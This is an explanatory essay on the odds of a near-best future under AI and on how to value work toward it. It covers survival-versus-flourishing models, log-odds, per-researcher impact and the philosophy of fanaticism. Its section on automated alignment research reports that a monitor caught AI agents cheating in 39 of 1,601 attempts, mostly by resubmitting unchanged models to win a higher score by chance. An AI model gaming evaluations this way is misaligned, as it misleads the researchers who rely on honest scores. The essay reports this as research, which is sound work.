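The most recent forecasts concern particular benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, a panel forecast in June and July 2026 what would follow from slow or rapid AI progress through 2030. If progress is rapid, the median expert expects American life expectancy to rise from 79 years to 95 by 2100, compared with 85 if it is slow. The median expert also expects rapid progress to result in 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria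 in 2050, instead of 1.65 million.

The panel was much less hopeful about happiness. When people around the world rated their lives from 0 to 10 in 2025, the average was 5.44. Most groups of forecasters expect only about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, however fast AI advances. Some of their reasons are that past upheavals didn't move the score, that people probably won't share the new wealth widely, and that there may be a crisis of purpose.

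Lives could improve even if the score stays flat, because people's standards may rise too. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a similar effect, in which each improvement makes the ideal seem further away. Still, the forecast is a reason not to assume that health and wealth will bring about a near-best future.

| Source | Figure | What it measures | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five-factor model | 1.6% | Share of futures with at least half the value of the best feasible one | Survival, no steering, and five independent factors |
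| MacAskill | 5–10% | Average value of the future compared with the best feasible one | Survival, which he thinks is more than 80% likely |
| Grace and colleagues | 10% | Median probability of an "extremely good" effect on humanity | Machines that outperform people at every task |
| *Future progress in artificial intelligence* | 24% | Probability of an "extremely good" effect on humanity, apparently a mean | Human-level machine intelligence |
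| Forecasting Research Institute | About 5.5 out of 10 | Average life satisfaction in 2040 | Slow or rapid AI progress by 2030 |

Averaging these figures would make no sense, even when they are all percentages, because they measure different things. For example, it would be a mistake to treat MacAskill's 5–10% as a probability and average it with the researchers' 10%.

None of the figures gives the probability of a near-best future in the real world. To estimate that, people would have to decide what makes a future valuable, then judge how likely others are to want the same thing and be able to get it. Two forecasters who disagree about what is valuable could therefore put the chance of a near-best future at 60% and 1%, even if they agree about everything AI will do and everything people will do with it.

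## The expected-value case for working on an unlikely outcome

Someone who gives a near-best future only a 1% chance may still have good reason to work for it. The value of the work depends on how much it changes that chance and on how much is at stake:

value of effort = (change in the probability of success) × (value of success − value of failure)

A drug that raises the survival rate for one cancer from 5% to 15% saves ten patients in every hundred, while a drug that raises the rate for a milder cancer from 90% to 92% saves two. If the drugs cost the same and equally many people need them, a hospital that can afford only one should buy the first, even though most people who take it will still die.

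The value of working on an unlikely outcome also depends on how good failure would be. In the earlier example, adding 0.001 to the chance of a 1,000-unit prize was worth 1 unit, because failure was worth nothing. If failure would still be worth 900 units, the same work is worth only 0.1 units. People who would be nearly as happy with common-sense utopia as with the best feasible future therefore have little reason to work on getting the second instead of the first.

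The last step, as before, is to compare the result with the best other use of the same effort.

### Survival and flourishing

MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, divides the task of improving the long-run future into two parts. Work on *survival* prevents near-term catastrophes such as extinction or humanity's permanent loss of control. Work on *flourishing* makes the future better if humanity avoids those catastrophes. In his model, the value of the future is

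*V* = *S* × *F*

where *S* is the probability of survival and *F* is the expected value of the future given survival, as a share of the best feasible future's value. With figures close to his own views, the model gives:

| | *S* | *F* | Value of the future | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | |
| Perfect survival | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Perfect flourishing | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

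Perfect flourishing would add 36 times as much as perfect survival. Even raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would be as good as removing all risk of catastrophe, since 0.8 × 0.125 = 1 × 0.1.

In general, the ratio between the two gains is

*S*(1 − *F*) / *F*(1 − *S*)

The ratio is 9,801 at *S* = 0.99 and *F* = 0.01, but 1.9 at *S* = 0.65 and *F* = 0.5. Someone with an easygoing moral view, who thinks that most futures with survivors would be close to the best, might put *F* at 0.9. With *S* at 0.8, the ratio is about 0.44, and survival has more room for improvement. So the figure of 36 depends on how rare near-best futures are, which is disputed.

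Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) adds that a world that needs saving is probably badly run in other ways. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and *F* at 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and *F* at 1%. On average, the risk is 20% and *F* is 10%, as before. But if a catastrophe would have happened without your help, there is a 95% chance that you live in the badly run world (0.38 / 0.40), so the future you saved has an expected value of only 1.9%. On these figures, perfect survival adds 0.0038 instead of 0.02, and the ratio rises from 36 to about 185.

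Forethought concedes that the correlation could be reversed. If computers can do far more with the same hardware, an AI takeover becomes more likely, but a good future could also contain more value.

The ratio compares two complete solutions, and nobody can deliver either. Because the best feasible future is set at the 99.99th percentile, reaching an *F* of 1 would take extraordinary success. Raising *F* by one percentage point is worth 8 times as much as raising *S* by the same amount. Neither figure measures how hard it is to raise *F* or *S*.

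### Neglectedness and tractability

A bigger problem isn't always a better one to work on. What one more person can add also depends on how many people are already working on the problem (its *neglectedness*) and how much progress more work would bring (its *tractability*). Roughly:

gain from one more person = (gain from solving the problem) × (share of it that doubling the work would solve) ÷ (people already working on it)

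The first row of this table comes from MacAskill's model. The next two are invented, with flourishing 100 times more neglected and 100 times less tractable than survival.

| | Survival | Flourishing |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from solving the problem | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Share that doubling the work would solve | 10% | 0.1% |
| People already working on it | 10,000 | 100 |
| Gain from one more person | 0.0000002 | 0.0000072 |

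The two differences cancel out, so the ratio is still 36. If doubling the work on flourishing solved only 0.001% of the problem, the ratio would fall to 0.36, and work on survival would be the better choice.

Forethought guesses that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival and 10 to 100 times less tractable. Survival is less neglected because people already want to survive. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million, which implies that Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion for a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point in the chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all. Hardly anyone would pay to make sure that distant galaxies are put to their best use.

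But this also makes flourishing harder to work on. People may support work on survival once they are shown that they are in danger, but to support flourishing they have to be persuaded to care about something new, perhaps against their own interests, as with rights for AI systems they would rather own. A single company can pay for safety research or a stockpile of masks, while governments have to agree with each other on rules for settling space. Early work may also come to nothing if superintelligence arrives within a few years, before a new field can produce anything.

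Forethought also has reasons for optimism, one of which is that tractability varies less than people expect. If doubling the work on a typical problem solves 10% of it, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the work, to make the same progress. A single doubling would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable. Most problems that people can usefully work on should therefore fall within a hundredfold range of tractability.

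*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* lists exceptions, including problems that may be insoluble in theory and problems for which there is no plan of attack. Teleportation may be both. Reaching a near-best future isn't known to be impossible, but it is hard to plan for if, as MacAskill thinks, people have almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like. Forethought proposes working on small versions of later problems. For example, rules for mining asteroids might set a precedent for dividing up galaxies. They might also be forgotten by then, and nobody can test this in advance.

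The other main reason is the history of AI safety. A decade ago the field seemed hopeless, with almost nowhere to work or donate, and now it has dozens of organisations. This shows that a neglected field can grow, but the number of organisations and the amount of donations don't measure how much risk the work has removed. A fair test would also count the fields that looked hopeless at first and stayed that way.

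Taken literally, Forethought's numbers imply that flourishing should rank far above survival, since Forethought puts the difference in scale at a factor of about 100 and expects the other two factors to cancel. Yet it concludes only that flourishing is at least roughly as high a priority as survival. MacAskill calls tractability the strongest argument against his view, and that caution seems right, because a guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 can't support a ranking that depends on a factor of 36.

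### Measuring progress in log-odds

Some people work to prevent a catastrophe from AI even though they expect to fail. In a 2022 post announcing a "Death with Dignity" strategy, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity's chance of survival was so low that doubling it would only take it from 0% to 0%. He suggested that people aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity, measured by the log-odds of survival. The post appeared on April Fools' Day, but he has expressed much the same view at other times.

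If the probability of success is *p*, the log-odds are

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and a probability of 0.001 has log-odds of about −6.9. Doubling the odds always adds the same amount to the log-odds. Measured this way, someone who raises the chance of survival from 0.001 to 0.002 earns about as much dignity as someone who raises it from a third to a half. Log-odds therefore show progress that rounding to the nearest percentage point would hide.

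Dignity is not the same as expected value, however. Going from a third to a half adds 0.167 to the probability of survival, about 167 times as much as going from 0.001 to 0.002. If a project adds a fixed 0.1 to the log-odds, its effect on the probability depends heavily on the starting point:

| Starting probability | Probability after adding 0.1 to the log-odds | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0011 | 0.0001 |
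| 0.01 | 0.0110 | 0.0010 |
| 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.025 |
| 0.99 | 0.9909 | 0.0009 |

For small changes, the gain in probability is about *p*(1 − *p*) times the change in log-odds, which is largest when *p* is 0.5 and close to zero when *p* is near 0 or 1. So two people can agree on how much a project changes the log-odds and still disagree about whether it is worth doing. An optimist might think it cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, while a pessimist might think it cuts the risk from 99% to 98%. The change in log-odds is similar, about 0.8 for the optimist and 0.7 for the pessimist, but the optimist expects ten times the benefit.

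Low odds can therefore weaken the case for effort, even though they don't appear in the formula at the start of this section. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post wrote that anyone who shared Yudkowsky's apparent beliefs about the odds might reasonably give up alignment research. The commenter would not sacrifice a large part of their present life for an astronomically small increase in the chance of a good future. Another replied that odds of 1 in 100 would be dire but still far too high to justify giving up, given how much the future could contain.

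Both could be right, because they have different odds in mind. Suppose a project adds 0.1 to the log-odds of survival, and we count only the eight billion people alive now. If the starting probability is 0.001, the project saves about 800,000 lives in expectation, which would justify a great deal of sacrifice. If it is one in a trillion, the project saves less than a thousandth of a life. Counting a vast enough future population would make the expected value large even at those odds, but that would justify the sacrifice only for someone prepared to stake a great deal on a probability that small.

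### Playing to your outs

Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepts Yudkowsky's goal of raising the log-odds but finds talk of dying demotivating. His alternative comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win the game. A player who will lose next turn unless they draw one of two cards from the 40 left in their deck should play so that drawing either card wins. This gives them a 5% chance of winning, while playing for a respectable defeat gives them none.

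Ladish thinks the two strategies are identical and only the mindset differs. Hope helps him get up in the morning, and he believes people can stay hopeful while knowing they will probably lose.

The comparison with cards is imperfect in two ways. First, Magic players know what is in their decks, while nobody has a list of the ways AI could go well. Ladish accepts this and suggests that people may need to spend most of their time looking for outs. Second, a heavy defeat in a card game is no worse than a narrow one, but some failed futures are worse than others, so a desperate play may lose something worth keeping.

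Yudkowsky had already warned against a similar way of thinking. Someone invents a clever scheme that works only if a convenient assumption is true. They reason that everyone is doomed if the assumption is false, so they may as well act as if it were true. Then they meet another unpleasant fact and do the same. If they make three such assumptions, each with an independent 10% chance of being true, they are planning for a world that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being real.

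The reasoning is sometimes sound. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 90% chance that the probability of survival is 0.001 and a 10% chance that it is 0.5. A project that adds 0.1 to the log-odds in either case raises her overall probability of survival by about 0.0026, and more than 95% of that increase comes from the hopeful case. She is therefore right to care most about how the project would do in that case.

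But this works only if the other case is almost hopeless. Suppose the chance of success there is 0.05, and a scheme would lower it to 0.04 by using up money and trust that other projects need. If the scheme adds 0.025 in the hopeful case, its overall effect is 0.1 × 0.025 − 0.9 × 0.01 = −0.0065. Someone who assumed the hopeful case would count only the gain. Yudkowsky also thinks that people overrate their schemes, and that if humanity survives, it will be because people who faced the facts were ready to use luck that nobody had predicted.

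Ladish distinguishes between assuming something because it is comfortable and working on something that has to succeed in any case. If every good outcome requires secure computers, for instance, a security engineer can sensibly work on them without believing that the other requirements will be met, though the value of the work depends on those requirements too.

### When one piece is missing

The log-odds table assumed that the same effort always adds the same amount to the log-odds. This is true in a model where success requires the quality of safety research to pass an unknown threshold, and people's uncertainty about the threshold follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve. Each equal improvement in quality then adds the same amount to the log-odds. If the threshold is probably far away, a small improvement is unlikely to cross it.

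Other problems have a different structure. Suppose success requires five independent things. The odds of success could be about one in a thousand in two different ways.

| | Chance of each requirement | Overall chance | Overall chance after raising one requirement to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One missing piece | Four at 0.9 and one at 0.001 | 0.0007 | 0.33 |
| Weak everywhere | Five at 0.25 | 0.0010 | 0.0020 |

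In the first case, the overall chance is very low, but supplying the missing piece raises it to about a third, so that work is an excellent use of effort. In the second case, a big improvement in one requirement adds only 0.001 to the overall chance. If other people raise the remaining four to 0.5 as well, the overall chance becomes 0.031, so each person's work is worth more when others are working on the rest.

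The piece may be missing because it is very hard to make. The first row is a reason for optimism only if someone has a realistic way to raise that 0.001.

The odds of success may also be low simply because hardly anyone has worked on the problem. Suppose nobody knows how much work a solution needs, and each doubling of the total work has the same 5% chance of producing one. Adding one person then raises the chance of success by about 0.07 percentage points in a field of 100 people, but by only about 0.0007 points in a field of 10,000. Under these assumptions, a new person helps most by joining early, when success still looks least likely.

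A moderate probability can be misleading too. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) points out that an overall estimate may combine some confidence that a great future is almost impossible with some confidence that it is very easy. If the true probability is 0.1, effort that adds 0.1 to the log-odds raises the probability by about 0.009. If there is instead a 90% chance that the true probability is 0.001 and a 10% chance that it is 0.991, the average is still 0.1, but the same effort adds only about 0.0002, roughly one-fiftieth as much. To judge how much good effort can do, people therefore need to know which possibilities the estimate combines.

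### What AI agents can fix

Recent research gives some evidence about how tractable alignment is. The 2026 essay *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* dates much of the field's progress to the previous four or five years, as more researchers joined and turned to language models. Part of the work now takes much less human labor, because AI systems can do it.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten problems to fix in small open models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw its score and tried again. The agents never saw the test questions,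 and the researchers used a further test that the agents didn't know about to check whether the improvements carried over.

The best methods reduced all ten problems while largely preserving the models' other abilities. They also beat the untrained models on the hidden tests and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven problems for which 28 experienced safety researchers had suggested methods, the agents' methods overtook the best human one after about six hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour each, so five working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding training hardware. The researchers received $150 an hour.

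This comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and no chance to test and revise it. The agents' best method was selected from roughly 150, so luck probably raised its score.

A smaller experiment came closer to how companies might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours reducing the same ten problems in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, while the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72%.

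These results strengthen the case that more effort can fix known, measurable problems, but it is much less clear how much they raise the chance of a good future. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Their method also needs a benchmark, so it can't help with a problem that nobody has noticed. And some problems may appear only after an AI system has worked for days, so nobody could try hundreds of fixes for them at half an hour each.

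A monitor also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating, but the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain why success on measurable problems may not extend to the rest of alignment. Someone eventually has to judge whether a new system is safe enough to release, and there are no known correct answers to check that judgment against. If developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones people don't notice. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but with a very powerful AI system, the first sign of one could be a catastrophe.

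Combining the evidence is difficult even if each piece is correct. Suppose ten tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous system. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. A 5% chance that they share a flaw that makes them all miss it raises that figure to at least 5%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-generated research to have more shared flaws than human research, because AI agents have the same training and often the same weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour).

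Choosing what to study is another task with no known correct answers. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six language models research published up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what human researchers published in 2026. The models took up many of the same tasks and methods but rarely found the same concrete approaches. This measure could penalise a model for having a better idea than the humans, but in a blind review, experts gave the lowest ratings to proposals that matched no human paper. In that review, the models trailed human authors most on their projects' likelihood of success.

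Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that giving their agents a human idea to start from didn't help. The two findings are compatible, because agents that get a score every half hour can recover from a poor first idea, while a researcher deciding how to align a superintelligence may not get a score.

All this evidence concerns *S* much more than *F*. A model that doesn't deceive its users makes a catastrophe less likely and could help people think more clearly about what they value. But no benchmark measures whether a society is heading for a near-best future, so agents have no score to improve by trial and error.

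### One person's share

Most people who work on AI will never run a project that noticeably changes humanity's odds. People therefore estimate *expected impact* by starting from what a whole field could achieve and calculating how much one more person adds.

The crudest way to estimate one researcher's effect is to divide the field's expected effect by the number of researchers. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, from April 2026, gives a middle estimate in which the field has a 50% chance of reducing the risk of extinction by 5%. If that means five percentage points and there are 2,500 researchers, each reduces the risk by an expected 0.5 × 0.05 / 2,500, or one in 100,000. The low estimate has a 1% chance of a 1% reduction and 10,000 researchers, which gives one in 100 million.

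This is an average, but someone deciding whether to join needs to know how much one more person would add. That amount should be smaller than the average, according to a comment on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety under different opinions*. A field of 500 people probably has much more than half the chance of averting disaster that a field of 1,000 has, because the first 500 do the most promising work.

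*How much does work in AI safety help the world?* describes a method that avoids this mistake. You estimate the risk of catastrophe from AI, the share of bad outcomes that doubling the field would avert, and the number of people who will be in the field by the time dangerous systems arrive. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives an estimate of how much one more person would reduce the risk.

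The table applies this method to two sets of invented inputs. It also assumes that if you don't take the job, someone else will do 70% of what you would have done, so only 30% of the effect is due to you.

| | Higher inputs | Lower inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe from AI | 10% | 1% |
| Share of bad outcomes averted by doubling the field | 5% | 1% |
| People in the field | 5,000 | 10,000 |
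| Effect of one more person | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| Effect after allowing for replacement | 3 in 10 million | 3 in 1 billion |
| Expected lives saved, out of 8 billion | 2,400 | 24 |
| Donations that would save as many, at $5,000 a life | $12 million | $120,000 |

With the higher inputs, hardly anyone could do as much good by taking another job and donating to a health charity, but with the lower inputs, a well-paid professional could do more by donating $5,000 a year for 25 years. Neither set of inputs is outlandish. The result is most doubtful in the second row, because nobody has measured how much risk doubling the field would remove.

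The comparison with donations counts only people alive today. *How much does work in AI safety help the world?* offers a different benchmark for people who care mainly about the long-run future. Fewer than ten billion people are alive, and together they may have a lot of influence over the future, so the average person's share is roughly one ten-billionth. If a career's chance of averting catastrophe is much lower than that, there are probably better ways to use one's share. Even the lower inputs give a chance well above this benchmark. But people who can choose between such careers probably have far more influence than average, so they should aim for a higher standard.

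A person's tiny effect on the risk also doesn't mean the whole project is unlikely to succeed. If 10,000 people each reduce the risk by one in a million, together they reduce it by one percentage point.

The same method would work for a near-best future, with *F* in place of the risk of catastrophe, but it would require an estimate of how much *F* would rise if twice as many people worked on it. Forethought's guess about the tractability of flourishing spans a factor of ten and is relative to the tractability of survival, which is also unknown.

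## Very small probabilities and the charge of fanaticism

A one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone alive saves 8,000 lives in expectation. The same arithmetic can justify giving up a career, or a thousand lives, for a one-in-a-googol chance (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros) of a good outcome, if the outcome is good enough. Critics call such reasoning fanatical, and some think people who work on AI for the sake of the far future reason this way.

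### A wager, a mugging and a charity

The oldest example is Pascal's Wager, an argument for believing in God by the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal. He held that believers gain infinite happiness if God exists. Suppose Ann thinks the probability that God exists is one in a million. Hájek and Jackson calculate the expected value of believing as 0.000001 × ∞ = ∞. Not believing has a finite expected value, so Ann should believe. The same conclusion follows from any probability above zero.

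Hájek objects that the calculation supports too many choices. If Ann tosses a coin and believes only if it lands heads, the expected value is ½ × ∞, which is also infinite. Believing only if she wins a lottery with a million tickets has infinite expected value too. Maximising expected value therefore doesn't favour believing outright over either gamble.

Bostrom's version of Pascal's mugging uses a finite prize. A mugger offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life, produced by magic, in return for his wallet. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and he puts the chance that the mugger is telling the truth at one in 10 quadrillion. The offer's expected value is therefore 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet. If he had thought the chance was lower, the mugger could have promised enough extra days to make up for it.

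One reply is that another mugger might reward Pascal just as well for refusing, so the two possibilities cancel out. But they cancel out completely only if they are equally likely. If the promise Pascal actually heard is even 2% more likely to be true than the opposite one, the offer is still worth two happy days, twice as much as the wallet.

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* gives a moral example called Dyson's Wager, after the physicist Freeman Dyson. You have $2,000 to give away. One charity will spend it on bed nets and is certain to prevent one death from malaria. The other researches computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The universe probably has the wrong structure for this to work, but if it does work, the computers could support infinitely many blissful lives. Expected value favours the research even if your donation has only a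 one in a googol chance of making it succeed, though funding it would then almost certainly mean letting someone die for nothing.

### What fanaticism claims

Fanaticism, as philosophers now use the word, concerns finite prizes. Wilkinson defines it as follows. For any probability *ε* above zero, however small, and any finite value *v*, there is some finite value *V* such that

*V* with probability *ε*, and 0 otherwise, is better than *v* for certain.

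This follows from the expected value rule if value has no upper limit. The gamble has an expected value of *εV*, so it beats the sure thing whenever *V* is greater than *v*/*ε*. If the sure thing is saving a million lives and the probability is 10⁻²⁰, the gamble is better for any prize of more than 10²⁶ lives. If value has an upper limit, there may be no large enough prize. With a limit of 1,000 units, a one-in-a-thousand chance has an expected value of at most 1 unit, so it is always worse than a certain 10 units.

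Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, applies this to utopia. In his example, humanity can either have hundreds of millions of years of justice, prosperity and happiness for certain, or take a one-in-a-googol chance of something better still, with instant annihilation otherwise. A fanatic has to say that the gamble would be better if the future it might bring were good enough, but most people would think that no future could be good enough to justify it.

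Wilkinson doesn't trust this reaction, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These are good reasons to doubt our instincts about small probabilities, but they don't show that we should give more weight to a chance of one in a googol, since the jurors treated a one-in-a-million chance as if it were much bigger.

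### Fifty thousand trades

There are also arguments for fanaticism that don't assume the expected value rule. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you 10 years with probability 0.999 and nothing otherwise. If you accept, he keeps offering further swaps, each of which multiplies the prize by ten and its probability by 0.999.

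| Trades accepted | Years of happy life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 0.5 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 2 × 10⁻²² |

Each trade looks like a bargain, but after 50,000 of them you will almost certainly die that night. The argument has two premises:

1. A slightly smaller chance of a prize is better if the prize grows by enough.
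2. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Together they imply that the last ticket is better than the first. The particular numbers don't matter, so the same reasoning leads from any sure good to any probability above zero. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that everyone must accept one of three things:

- *Recklessness*: the long shot really is better. This is almost the same as fanaticism.
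- *Timidity*: at some point, no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a tiny drop in its probability.
- *Intransitivity*: every ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

In everyday life people avoid both recklessness and timidity. Francis says in a *Summary* of the paper that it would be timid to run out of toilet paper because a car might kill you on the way to the shops, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark because you might win the lottery tomorrow. The devil's trades don't allow this moderation. You could stop when the chance falls to a half, but then you would have to refuse the next trade even if it multiplied the prize by a trillion. Intransitive preferences can also lose you money. If you would pay a penny for each trade, and another penny to swap the last ticket for the first, the devil can repeat the cycle until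 you have no money left.

### Ancient Egypt

Timidity has a stranger consequence. Suppose Ann has to choose between two projects, X and Y. She knows that life in ancient Egypt may have gone slightly better than historians believe, though she can't affect it. The table gives the value of each project in three possible cases.

| | Probability 0.5 | Probability 0.001 | Probability 0.499 |
|---|---|---|---|
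| X | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Egypt | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| X and Egypt | 1,000,010 | 0 | 0 |
| Y and Egypt | 10 | 10 | 0 |

X is clearly better than Y, since its prize is far larger and far more likely. But if Ann includes Egypt, she compares a 0.5 chance of 1,000,010 units with a 0.501 chance of 10. If she is timid about that drop in probability, she must say X is no better, however large its prize. Her choice then depends on what happened in Egypt thousands of years ago. The numbers are only an example, but every timid person is timid about some drop in probability, and a similar table exists for that drop.

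This is the Egyptology argument, which has two premises besides transitivity. *Stochastic dominance* is the principle that one option is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level. *Separability* is the principle that adding the same background to both options never changes which is better.

In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) shows that these two premises can't both be true without exception. The proof, which builds on work by the philosopher Zachary Goodsell and others, uses the St Petersburg game. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 units if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The expected value is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + …, or 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite.

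Suppose there is one extra coin toss. Ann can bet on heads, so that she plays the game if the coin lands heads and gets nothing if it lands tails, or she can make the opposite bet. The two bets are equally good. Suppose also that people in a distant galaxy have already bet on heads, using the same coins.

| Ann's bet | Chance of ½ | Chance of ¼ | Chance of ⅛ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, like the galaxy | 0 in total | 4 | 8 |
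| Tails, unlike the galaxy | 2 in total | 4 | 8 |

The rows continue in the same way, so the bet on tails gives a better total. But separability implies that the two totals are equally good, because the bets were equally good without the galaxy. In this case, at least, what happens far away does affect how the bets compare.

Wilkinson responds in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* by applying separability only when the background is statistically independent of the choice. Ann's bets don't meet this condition, because what happens in the galaxy depends on the same coins. The tables about Egypt don't meet it either, so he needs a new argument. He supposes that Ann is extremely uncertain about how things went in Egypt, which could have been very good or very bad. If she is uncertain enough and the long shot has the higher expected value, then adding Egypt's value to both options makes the long shot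 more likely than the sure thing to reach any given level of total value. So the long shot is better with Egypt included, and by the restricted principle it is better without Egypt too.

This avoids the contradiction, but Wilkinson's premises imply almost everything that the expected value rule does. For example, they would not allow Ann to prefer saving ten lives for certain to an even chance of saving 21 or none. Anyone who finds that preference reasonable has a reason to doubt the restricted principle. Russell finds the debate unstable because the full-strength versions of some attractive principles rule out fanaticism, while versions weakened to avoid contradictions support it.

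### Two islands

Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism* gives an argument that doesn't involve distant galaxies or a series of trades. A volcano threatens two islands, and you have the only rescue boat. You are certain to reach the small island, where one person lives. Four people live on the large island, but you have only a one-in-three chance of reaching it.

Suppose first that nobody knows who is on which island. Each of the five people has a 1/5 chance of being on the small one, so heading there gives each a 3/15 chance of survival. Heading for the large island gives each a 4/5 × 1/3 = 4/15 chance. Since everyone has a better chance that way, it seems better to head for the large island. Learning who is on which island shouldn't change this, because saving one person is as good as saving another.

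With *n* people on the small island, *m* on the large one and a probability *p* of reaching it, the large island is better whenever

*pm* > *n*

That is fanaticism about saving lives. If *p* is 10⁻²⁰, you should leave one person to die for a 10⁻²⁰ chance of saving more than 10²⁰ people. No one ever has to weigh a bigger benefit to themselves against a smaller chance of getting it, so even people who usually ignore tiny probabilities may accept that everyone is better off. They could still ignore tiny probabilities when judging the outcome as a whole, but Kowalczyk finds this implausible because it means ignoring a chance that every person affected has reason to care about.

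He also explains why someone who accepts the argument might still refuse particular long shots. Suppose an expert says that a donation has a one-in-80-quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives, or 1.25 lives in expectation. If the estimate could be wrong by one in 100 quadrillion either way, the true expected value could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25 lives. A donor could then reasonably doubt that the donation is better than saving one life for certain.

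### What unlimited prizes lead to

Fanaticism has paradoxes of its own. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a ticket for a separate St Petersburg game. The tickets are equally good, so Ben has no reason to swap. But he knows before he plays that he will win a finite amount, and that once he learns what it is, he will wish he had Ann's ticket instead.

Beckstead and Thomas show that rejecting the expected value rule doesn't avoid this problem. Anyone who is reckless can construct a similar game by choosing each prize so that a small chance of it is better than getting the previous prize for certain, which makes the game better than every one of its possible results.

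Recklessness also leads back to Pascal's Wager. If a tiny chance of some huge but finite prize is better than a long and happy life, the same chance of an infinite prize must be better too. A reckless person will therefore give up any finite good for any chance of an infinite one, unless they have proof that the infinite one is impossible.

These problems don't show that unlimited value is incoherent. According to Tarsney, Goodsell has constructed a consistent decision theory that allows it and keeps many of the usual principles. But allowing unlimited value means giving up some principles that seem obvious in finite cases.

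### A ceiling on value

The simplest way to refuse the devil is to put an upper limit on value. Suppose 10 billion happy years are worth 999,999 units and no number of years could be worth more than a million. Then a 0.999 chance of a longer life is worth at most 999,000 units, which is less than the 10 billion years are worth, so you should stop trading.

Beckstead and Thomas object that this makes people absurdly cautious. Suppose a coin toss will give you 10 billion happy years if it lands heads and an hour of misery if it lands tails. For one extra second of misery on tails, you could have 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads. If 10 billion years is close enough to the ceiling, on this view you should refuse, because the extra years add less value than the extra second of misery takes away.

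A ceiling doesn't get rid of long shots, either. In another of their examples, people in a utopia have good records of a long and happy history, but their historians can't quite rule out that an earlier generation invented the records to hide a terrible past. The utopians can choose a policy that slightly benefits everyone if the records are true, or one that benefits a few people only if the records were invented. If the records are true, the world is already close to its ceiling, and benefits to everyone add almost nothing. So the utopians may have to choose the second policy, although it will almost certainly help nobody.

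They could avoid this by applying the ceiling only to the difference they make, but Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples showed that such views have odd results too. It is also hard to believe in a limit on how bad things can get, since a millionth year of torture seems no less bad than the first. Without such a limit, people would still have to make any finite sacrifice to avoid a tiny chance of something bad enough.

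### Ignoring small chances

The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton propose that people may ignore sufficiently improbable outcomes. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested much the same in a letter of 1714. People who do this can refuse to give Pascal's mugger their wallets, even if they think value has no limit.

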